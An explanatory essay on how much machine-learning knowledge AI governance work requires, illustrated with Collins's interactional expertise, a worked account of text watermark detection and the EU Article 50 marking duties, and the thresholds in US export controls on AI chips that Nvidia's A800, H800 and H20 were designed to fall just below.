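# How much technical knowledge AI governance work needs, and what literature synthesis contributes to policy

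## What AI governance work consists of

AI governance is the norms, laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Lawyers, economists, political scientists, civil servants, engineers and company policy staff all do some of this work. They disagree about how much someone needs to know about machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI systems, to do it well.

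Part of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the field. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Within this field, technical AI governance covers the technical analysis and tools that support governance, such as methods for checking what a system can do or where a chip is. The paper adds that some governance problems, such as how to give affected countries a proper part in international decisions, may depend mostly on non-technical solutions. An engineer who designs tamper-resistant chips and a diplomat who negotiates seats on an international body are both doing AI governance, but no single level of technical knowledge could suit both, so it makes more sense to ask how much each task needs.

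### Six tasks

AI governance work starts with noticing that something needs to be governed. Reuel and colleagues give the example of tracking advances in AI video generation to predict the risk from deepfakes (fabricated footage of real people) and show that a response is needed. This means connecting a change in what AI systems can do with a harm that legislators care about.

Synthesising evidence means finding, appraising and combining many studies to establish what researchers know about a question and how firmly they know it. In one review that Reuel and colleagues describe, Shelby and colleagues used 172 research papers to sort the harms of algorithmic systems into five categories. A related activity, research distillation, means re-explaining existing research so that others can understand and use it faster. It is unrelated to model distillation, in which developers train one AI model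 on another's outputs. A distiller is a person whose main work is evidence synthesis or research distillation.

Developing a policy means turning a goal into a proposal. *Aptitudes for AI governance work*, an essay by a researcher with about three years in the field, gives the example of a licensing regime under which AI companies would need a third party's approval before training certain kinds of system. The regime's designers would have to know how the institutions involved behave in practice as well as on paper, and weigh side effects. For a different proposal, a ban on large technology firms buying AI start-ups, the essay lists considerations such as the pace of AI progress, the Western lead over China and the prospects for later safety regulation, few of which are machine learning questions.

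Drafting turns the proposal into binding words and numbers. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips, in October 2022, the rules set a performance threshold. According to *Technical governance*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the chip maker Nvidia was within months selling Chinese customers a new product with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. This gap came from how the rules were drafted rather than from a lack of political will. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another gap in the same controls, which had let companies use restricted chips remotely through the cloud.

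Enforcing a rule means checking that people obey it. In an early trial of such checks in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested chatbot models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release. Both companies took part voluntarily, as 80,000 Hours noted at the time, though a law might one day require such tests.

Finally, AI governance work includes persuading policymakers. A typical task is explaining to a senator's staffer what a compute threshold (an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies) would mean in practice. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge in government posts of this kind.

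### The machine learning behind the rules

A few ideas recur in almost every proposal. Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. What a model does is determined by its weights, the numbers inside the function, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Engineers don't write down what the model learns, so developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

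Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on more specialised examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to remove the refusals. Inference means running the finished model. A user types a question, and the chips compute a reply without changing the weights. The same model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before replying.

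Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote operations per second, a measure of speed with a confusingly similar name, so rules about chips usually concern speed, while rules about models concern the total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days if they ran at full speed, which in practice they do not. This arithmetic is enough to see why regulators are much more interested in large clusters of chips than in single ones.

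An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. If a model helps a tester break into a server, it has that capability, but if it fails, the tester may only have asked in the wrong way. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. People can then run and fine-tune the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule that relies on the developer to monitor users or withdraw a product therefore fails for an open-weight model, although it works for one kept on the company's own servers.

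### Talking physics without doing it

Understanding those paragraphs takes far less expertise than training a model, and the usual terms for the expertise in between come from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguished three levels that a sociologist might reach in a science under study. With no expertise, the sociologist cannot even analyse the field. Interactional expertise is enough to "interact interestingly" with its practitioners, and contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the science itself. In AI governance, interactional expertise means knowing the field's language and arguments well enough to question its practitioners, without being able to do its research.

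Collins's main example was himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to the conferences of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein predicted. He could not do their calculations, write their papers or help build their apparatus, but he learned to argue with them. In 2000 he challenged Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether it was safe to build instruments four kilometres long. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", a configuration the big machines would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish granted that a new configuration could bring new noise, though only of a kind he considered tedious rather than fundamental.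 Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, use the exchange to show how demanding this sort of fluency is. They also make clear that the decision stayed with Barish, who had to answer for it.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a later test of Collins himself. A physicist sent seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other specialists read the paired answers and tried to identify which were Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins as the physicist. In a new round in 2015, specialists marked written answers to eight questions out of a total of 32 points. Gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, Collins scored 25, astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

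Those scores, from a dozen or so people in all, bear on an objection in Physics World's *Spot the physicist*. Its reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a fluent sociologist, because experience of doing physics and general mathematical skill must count for more than a qualitative grasp of the issues. The physicists from neighbouring fields did clearly worse than Collins on verbal questions. But a referee may have to check a derivation, which the imitation game never asked anyone to do, so the objection holds for work that includes calculation.

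Two of Collins's observations matter for people who summarise research. The first is that documents alone can mislead an outsider. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that claimed a link between gamma-ray bursts and his own earlier, discredited detections. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Specialists had stopped believing Weber, which an outsider could not have learned from the paper. A distiller who works only from documents risks taking such a paper seriously. The second is that fluency in a field goes out of date, probably faster in machine learning than in physics. In the 2015 test Collins was sure that the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why a detector might go underground, then discovered that his own explanation was a decade out of date.

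The 2002 paper also describes how, after the Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria, government scientists ignored local farmers who knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers did not have to become fluent in radiation science. Only one side needed to understand the other's expertise to combine the two, and it should have been the scientists. By the same reasoning, a lawyer and an engineer can draft a sound rule together if either understands enough of the other's field.

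Applied to governance, the distinction suggests the following assignment. It is a first guess, which evidence about each task could overturn.

| Task | What the person must be able to do | Expertise in AI it seems to call for |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a problem | Tell a real advance from an advertised one | Interactional; contributory where finding the problem takes new experiments |
| Synthesising evidence | Judge which studies specialists believe, and why | Interactional |
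| Developing a policy | Foresee how developers would react; ask engineers the right questions | Interactional, plus knowledge of institutions |
| Drafting the rule | Choose a measurable quantity that is hard to game | Interactional, with a specialist to check the measurement |
| Enforcing it | Build and run evaluations, inspections and monitoring devices | Contributory |
| Persuading decision-makers | Explain a point correctly and survive the follow-up question | Interactional, often at a modest level |

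Some of the work falls outside the table's last column. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) separates the technical phase of a public decision, which produces knowledge, from the political phase, which settles preferences and priorities. People need expertise to contribute to the technical phase, but only a stake in the outcome to take part in the political phase. How likely an AI system is to help someone build a weapon is a technical question, but further study of machine learning will not settle how much of that risk a country should accept.

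### From reading papers to building devices

Career advice has moved in both directions along this scale. In 2017 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, borrowed Collins's term in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. He advised newcomers to read about three AI papers a week and to aim for "at least attaining interactional expertise", which he described as being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. That is a much lower bar than ten years among the physicists. In 2015 Collins and Evans had warned against an "interactional expertise lite" claimed without long immersion among specialists. The ability to make conference small talk may still be enough for many policy jobs, but it would not have enabled Collins to ask Barish the question he did.

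Five years later, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) called for engineers. It argued that AI agreements and regulations need means of enforcement that governments would accept, and that these largely did not exist. Its examples include devices on chips that count computations and equipment that finds hidden data centres by their heat. One expert estimated that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time staff were then doing such work with a focus on large-scale risks.

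80,000 Hours listed technical governance as a recommended career path in its own right by 2026. According to its guide, policy organisations are badly short of technical people, but many of the roles need less technical expertise than applicants assume. A bachelor's degree in computer science often counts for a lot in Washington, though its holder may think it modest. An organisation that wants to draw people into a field has some reason to make entry look easy, so employers' actual requirements are better evidence of how much technical knowledge the work needs.

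### Three claims

Three claims run through this advice and the arguments around it:

1. Most policy work needs only modest technical knowledge.
2. People who can read a scattered literature and report it accurately are especially valuable.
3. Some governance work still rewards very high technical skill. The standard example is the mathematics of race models, which describe competing AI developers who trade safety against speed.

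The first and third are compatible because they concern different things. The first concerns minimum technical knowledge, the least a person must understand about AI systems to do a given task without serious error. The third concerns the technical ceiling, the level beyond which more skill no longer improves the work. On a graph of work quality against technical skill, the minimum is where the curve first reaches an acceptable standard and the ceiling is where it goes flat, and the position of one does not determine the position of the other. In the chip controls example, a generalist who knows that a chip has several specifications can see that a manufacturer could redesign the chip to avoid a rule tied to just one of them. A chip architect can also work out which specification the manufacturer would find cheapest to sacrifice, and a better architect can work it out more exactly. For briefing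 a senator's staffer, the curve probably flattens much sooner.

The most advanced technical knowledge that AI governance work uses may also come from a different discipline than the minimum it requires. For example, finding the equilibrium of a race model (a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own) takes game theory, and a strong mathematician could do it with little knowledge of how neural networks work.

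More engineering does not always help. A commenter on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* cites an account of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in which engineers pursued a better monitoring system than the parties politically required. This delayed negotiations and let the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees were too weak.

Each of these claims could be wrong independently of the others. The claim that the minimum is low is wrong if generalists keep making serious mistakes that a little more study would not have prevented. The case for distillers weakens if decision-makers ignore good syntheses, or if software can produce them as reliably as distillers do. The claim that the ceiling is high is wrong, at least for race models, if the elaborate models lead to the same advice as the simple ones.

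## The technical minimum for policy researchers

A former machine learning engineer who had also briefly worked as a researcher argued in a short online post that AI governance work mostly does not require a technical background. He wrote the post while he was trying to move into governance and talking to many people who already worked in it.

He thought policy people should know how AI companies train, test and deploy their models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An online machine learning course teaches none of this, and he expected one to be enjoyable but not to make anyone better at governance. It would be more useful to make friends with a few engineers and ask them what working at an AI company is like. Taking a job there, technical or otherwise, would teach more but be a bigger commitment.

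His one technical demand was that policy people be willing to read a little about the technology behind fashionable terms. For example, he thought a policymaker should be able to read a few papers on watermarking and learn that a watermark tags a model's output as machine-made, and that nobody yet had a tried and tested way of doing it. In his experience, people without technical training went wrong when they used the word freely but could not name a method or say how well any of them worked.

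He admitted that he had not justified many of these claims. A former engineer may also underestimate how much his training helps him read papers. His preference for conversation over coursework does fit Collins's experience among the physicists, although friends who work at an AI company will tend to give an insider's view of it. Watermarking is a good test of his view because it has gone from a policy idea to a legal duty since he wrote.

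### How a text watermark works

A language model writes from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to change how the token is drawn. Companies have since adopted other methods, but this one is still the easiest to understand.

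1. The program combines the token it has just written with a secret key, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator sorts the whole vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share g of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The lists change with every new token.
3. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount and then draws the next token as usual.

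When several words would work equally well, the extra score usually leads the model to pick a green one, but when only one word makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the model picks it even if it is red. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

In a text of T tokens that nobody has marked, about gT will be green by luck. The detector measures how far the actual count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

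z = (green count − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Suppose g is 0.5 and the passage has 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A passage with 130 green tokens scores 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at 4, a score that unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000, so the detector reports a watermark. If someone then paraphrases the passage and the green count drops to 110, the score falls to 1.4 and the detector no longer reports a watermark.

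Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.4 would catch the paraphrase, but a university that checked 100,000 essays written without any AI would then wrongly flag about 8,000 of them, compared with about three at a threshold of 4. Testing longer texts is a better remedy, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of length. If 55% of the tokens are green, as in the paraphrased passage, the score reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens.

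In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own trial, with a small open model and passages of 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts. Most of the passages it missed left little choice of words, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text. Computer code poses the same problem. The researchers also warned that the formula does not account for one source of false alarms. A person who repeats a phrase that happens to be green scores the same points each time, unless the detector counts the phrase only once.

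In their abstract, they promise detection "from a short span of tokens" with "negligible impact on text quality". They also calculated that an attacker who altered 200 tokens of a fully green text of 1,000 tokens would still leave a score of 6.3. Both claims in the abstract are fair, but someone who read only those would expect watermarks to survive editing better than the 200-token example suggests. The warning about predictable text is on the paper's second page, so a reader who followed the engineer's advice to read slightly below the surface would have found it.

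### What a watermark proves in 2026

In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (May 2025), Bucknall, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, used watermarking as his example of policy running ahead of the technology. He recalled that watermarking had been enormously popular in policy circles a couple of years earlier, although nobody knew whether a watermark could withstand someone determined to remove it. He also asked what a watermark on text was supposed to achieve when anyone could reword the text.

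Companies have since begun watermarking text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes the watermark in new versions of Claude, the company's family of language models. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Normally, a random number determines the choice between words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark makes that choice depend instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone with a record of the moves could work out that they came from pi.

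Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages, on factual statements that allow only one right word, and on most code. Light editing will probably leave some of the mark, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result means Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would have a different key and perhaps a different method.

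If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. The watermark may disappear if Claude writes the essay and the student translates it by other means. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation and paraphrase among the reasons a detector may miss Claude's work. On some older models, changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks words can also make the watermark unreliable. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses, so these admissions deserve more trust than its assurance that watermarking doesn't harm quality.

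Critics dispute that assurance, saying that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind comparison that found no significant difference between user ratings of marked and unmarked answers. Both Bontcheva and Anthropic are defending their own work. Academic studies of various watermarks have found some drawbacks, such as models following instructions less well. A policy researcher can't settle the dispute by reading, but can avoid telling a minister that experts agree.

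Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm the watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 using only prompts and replies. He first used a published test that makes a model copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is present, different digits should shift the choice in consistent ways. The test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself, but it found nothing on Fable in any of ten set-ups. He showed that the test can miss a watermark if the watermarking program treats words in the prompt as already used, because the program then leaves the word being tested unmarked.

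Desyatirikov's redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two related models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But 44% of the requests to Fable ended in refusals. These clustered around certain digits, which broke a condition he had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an equally large shift. He recorded the result as inconclusive. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two related models, and a similar shift then appeared in one of them, which he counts as evidence for a real watermark. This is one researcher's audit of one company, but if a specialist with thousands of replies cannot confirm a watermark without the key, a regulator will need the key or the company's own detector.

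### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed several transparency duties. A company that supplies an AI system must make sure that people know when they are dealing with one. It must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use such systems must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, suppliers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide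 annual turnover, whichever is higher. A very similar Californian law also came into force on 2 August, according to a commentary from CREATe, a copyright research centre.

A chatbot whose output carries an invisible watermark still needs a visible notice telling people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) states in its guidelines on Article 50 that marks users cannot perceive are insufficient for this purpose, even if they suit the separate marking duty.

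The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Independent experts explain how to meet these requirements in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They concede that in most cases no single technique meets all four. For images, audio and video, they therefore ask for both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Companies must watermark any such text longer than 200 tokens, even though watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, because its less reliable results could mislead other people.

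The code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs it. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Those that haven't signed must persuade the authorities that their own method is adequate. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says that no existing solution meets all four legal criteria, and that anyone checking a text for watermarks currently has to try each company's system in turn.

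A watermark on a text doesn't show that the law required one. Mondaq lists AI-assisted translation among the routine editing tasks exempt from the legal marking duty, but Claude's translations are watermarked anyway. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to confine it to Europe.

### Which parts a policy researcher needs

One of the engineer's two facts, that a watermark tags a model's output, is still true. The other, that nobody has a tried and tested method, now needs qualifying. Large companies use watermarks on all their new models and the law requires them, but they still fail on short or reworded text. A researcher who learned only the 2023 version might advise a government that a requirement to mark AI output was impossible, months after one had come into force.

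A legislator might propose watermarks so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine, even though people can't see the marks. A newspaper might take the absence of a watermark as evidence that a human wrote something. A university might treat a watermark as proof of cheating and punish a student who wrote an essay in Portuguese and used AI to translate it. Avoiding these errors requires knowing what positive and negative detection results mean, who holds the key, and roughly what destroys the watermark, but not how to build one.

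Knowledge of how companies deploy models, which the engineer valued most, helps researchers avoid another mistake, assuming that a watermark is built into the model. In both methods above, a program adds the watermark as it picks the next token. The developer can therefore watermark an old model's output without retraining the model, as Anthropic has done. For the same reason, anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run them with software that leaves the watermark out, although some researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights. An introductory machine learning course would cover how training adjusts the weights but might never mention how a program picks tokens.

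A policy researcher can rely on specialists for how the program turns a key into random numbers, the proof of how many green tokens to expect, and the design of an audit such as Desyatirikov's. The formula for z is a borderline case. Few policy jobs would require calculating it, but working through it once shows that a stricter detector leads to fewer false accusations but misses more watermarked text. This tradeoff is elementary statistics, so a researcher with a free month would probably gain more from a statistics course than from one on neural networks, at least for this topic.

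The technical minimum rises as a proposal becomes more exact. Bucknall describes a progression from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, where each step needs more technical detail. Proposing that AI text should be detectable takes no technical knowledge, but deciding that the duty starts at 200 tokens took discussions with the major providers. The chairs of that work included a professor of text analytics and a professor of computer science.

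### What employers ask for

To find out what employers want, one researcher held semi-structured interviews with people who were hiring in AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. He also spoke to two people about technical work. Every organisation wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals, and said that few candidates could.

Employers' technical requirements were modest. For policy development, they wanted people who knew roughly how modern AI systems work and how AI could cause serious harm. A science or engineering degree was useful but unnecessary if the person was comfortable with probability, statistics and expected value. Employers also wanted researchers who could learn a new area quickly and weigh different kinds of evidence without relying too heavily on expert opinion, a single study or a single game theory model. Jobs closer to government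 required more technical knowledge. Staff there might have to learn the details of chips and chip factories at short notice, and a stronger scientific background helps with that.

Some interviewees thought that junior researchers underrated knowing a lot of facts about how a particular government makes decisions, how developers train the most advanced models, how earlier technologies came under regulation, and what competition or privacy law already covers. They thought junior researchers overrated inside knowledge of who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up on the job. The engineer was recommending inside knowledge of AI companies, so this doesn't contradict him. But it suggests that he left out half of the minimum, since a researcher who understands deployment but not legislation will propose things that no one has the power to do.

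The evidence is thin. The interviewer described his sample only as a small number of people, and he presented the remarks about junior staff as anecdotal. Employers described the people they hoped to hire, who may differ from the people who do the job well. The two research organisations he named, GovAI and Rethink Priorities, were both looking for work on advanced AI, so their answers may not apply to a consumer protection agency or a trade union. One reader pointed out that policy skills do not transfer well between countries, and that someone highly qualified for this work in Britain could be badly underqualified in the United States or India.

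The 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours sets a higher minimum. It says almost any job in technical governance requires quantitative skills, enough understanding of AI to follow machine learning research papers, and some programming, though it relaxes the programming requirement for people with substantial skills in other relevant areas. It also says that explaining technical ideas clearly to non-experts, such as why a model's weights are hard to keep secure, often matters more than being at the research frontier. Several experts consulted for the review considered helping technical and policy people understand each other one of the most useful skills in the field.

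The review covers the technical end of governance, so its requirements are better read as an upper limit on what a general policy researcher needs. Read that way, it agrees with the interviews and the engineer that people should be able to read research but don't have to do it. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that works on AI risk and appears in the review's list of places to work. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the agreement between these sources as independent confirmation. None of them compares the work of policy researchers who know more machine learning with the work of those who know less, which would test the advice directly.

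### A policymaker and the price of fine-tuning

A single missing fact can affect a policymaker's views, as an anecdote from American policy circles suggests. An influential policymaker reportedly came to favour restrictions on the open release of certain models after learning that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the computation used to train it initially.

Fine-tuning a model costs less than training it mostly because it uses less text. For a given model, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and someone else later fine-tunes it on 10 million, the fine-tuning takes about a millionth of the computation. A small group could therefore afford to strip the safeguards from an openly released model. A person who assumes that training and fine-tuning cost about the same will think that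 only a large company could do this.

The published story is second-hand and includes no names. The contractor who told it was working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and trying to persuade technical people to enter policy, a purpose the story suited well. It is at best an example of how ignorance of one fact can affect a decision, and how often this happens is unknown.

Even if the story is accurate, the conclusion does not follow from the fact alone. Cheap fine-tuning also lets a hospital or a small university adapt a model it could never have trained, which is a reason to favour open release. A policymaker who had heard that example first might have reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who knows only one technical fact is easily led by whoever supplied it, so an adviser should at least know the main facts on each side of a dispute. In this case, learning them would take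 perhaps an hour.

### Questions a policy researcher should be able to answer

The watermarking and fine-tuning cases suggest a working test. Before recommending a rule about an AI system, a policy researcher should be able to answer these questions in a few sentences each:

1. What happens to a model between the start of training and its public release, and when could an outsider inspect it or stop it?
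2. How much cheaper is fine-tuning than training, and who can afford it?
3. If the developer publishes the weights, which safeguards survive, and which depend on the developer's own servers?
4. What can the developer change after release without training the model again?
5. If a test finds no dangerous capability, what might explain that other than the capability being absent?
6. How often does a detection method raise a false alarm, how often does it miss, and who bears the cost of each error?
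7. Who could check a company's claim without the company's cooperation?
8. What would someone who wanted to evade the rule do, and how much effort would it take?
9. What exactly does the rule measure, and could a company change that number without changing anything that matters?
10. Who has the duty, since what date, and what did the law already require of them?
11. Which of these answers came from someone who gains if people believe them?

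The researcher will often need a specialist's help, particularly with questions 6 to 9. At minimum, the researcher needs to know that the question should be asked, understand the specialist's reply, and notice if the specialist has answered a different question. Question 9 also applies to legal thresholds for chips and computation, where the details can be much harder.

An obvious objection is that such knowledge goes out of date within months. For example, Desyatirikov chose two Claude models as unmarked controls for his audit, and on 23 September 2026 Anthropic's table still listed both as having no text watermark. By 8 November the table listed both as marked, and by 3 December it covered 19 models, every one with a text watermark in at least some of its output. A briefing written in September would have been wrong before the end of the year, and a researcher who had spent weeks memorising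 it would have gained little.

But some of the knowledge lasts longer. The statistics that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in 2023 still explain why a detector struggles with a short paragraph in 2026, although companies have changed how they mark text. The difference between weights on a company's server and weights on a stranger's computer also remains relevant. Both are worth learning properly. Lists of models, legal deadlines and access rules are worth looking up when needed and recording with a date. Learning where engineers get their news, as the engineer advised, is a sensible way to hear that an answer has changed.

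Staying current takes regular time, and a researcher who spends a year on another subject will have to redo some of the reading. It isn't always clear which facts will last. In 2023, the claim that text watermarks were too unreliable for practical use might have seemed as durable as the statistics behind them. Researchers should put the date in the sentence itself, as in "on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's text detector was in private preview", so that later readers know what to check.

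## Rules that turn on a technical measurement

The law on watermarks lets companies choose a method, so a policy researcher can understand it without knowing how to build a watermark. Other rules depend on a number. A chip or model above the number needs a licence or a safety report, and one just below it doesn't. Whoever chooses the number has to know what an engineer could change to get under it, what the change would cost, and how useful the product would still be. This problem has come up several times since 2022 in American controls on AI chips, and a similar one arises in laws on AI models that set thresholds for training compute.

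### Two conditions joined by "and"

The American export rule of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government would normally refuse one. The rule covered only chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance.

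The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score at either precision. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a chip that many developers then used to train large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

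312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions. Nvidia's altered version for China, the A800, had the same score of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. The rule required both conditions, so it did not apply to the A800. The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, so the change was equivalent to removing four of them. In Nvidia's next generation, the H100 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800, the version for China, was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 GB/s, so the rule did not apply to it either.

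The condition on links had a sound technical basis. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which each do part of the calculation and share their results. If the links are slow, the chips have to wait. But engineers can reduce the waiting, for example by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next, so cutting link speed by a third need not slow training by a third. A year later the Bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

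Any careful reader could see from the word "and" that a chip escaped the rule by failing one condition, but predicting how little a slower link would hurt Nvidia's customers required experience training models across many chips. The drafters did foresee that Nvidia might try the simpler workaround of selling an ordinary A100 with a software limit that the buyer could remove, so the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted link speed.

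Part of the gap was a deliberate compromise. In her briefing to companies on the new rule, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) explained that the Bureau had kept the measures narrow to disturb trade as little as possible. They would apply only to the most advanced chips "that exist today", so chips developed later could fall outside them. The condition on links also kept fast gaming chips out of the rule, since these don't need to exchange much data with one another. When the Bureau later dropped the condition, it had to write a separate exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

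Haste also contributed. The Bureau consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but judged the threat too urgent for a longer process and asked for public comments only after publication. It later defended this by pointing out that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. One company or trade group contacted the Bureau soon after publication and found that it "did not seem ready" to explain its own rule.

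The drafters also lacked some knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, and the Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The A100 scores 4,992 if that counts as two operations, but only 2,496, far below the limit, if it counts as one. The published record contains no evidence that chip makers asked for the condition on links, and the 43 public comments arrived after the rule was in force.

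### Performance per square millimetre

The Bureau of Industry and Security's replacement rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed the condition on links and defined how to count operations. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links, so the rule covered the A800 and H800.

If the rule had limited only the score, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The new rule applied to any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a manufacturer cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664 and still have a density of 6.0, so the rule would cover them.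 If the manufacturer cut it into four, each would score 1,248 and fall below the 1,600 threshold. The customer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which would cost more and reduce speed, so the rule discouraged this workaround but did not prevent it.

The Bureau created a second tier below these limits for less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. The tier covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A company that wanted to sell one of these chips to China had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days to learn whether it objected.

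Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area of about 814 mm² gives a density of 2.9, just below 3.2. If the chip had performed 150 trillion operations per second, the second tier would have covered it.

| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Score per mm² | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Within the 2022 limits? | Within the 2023 limits? |
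|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes | No |
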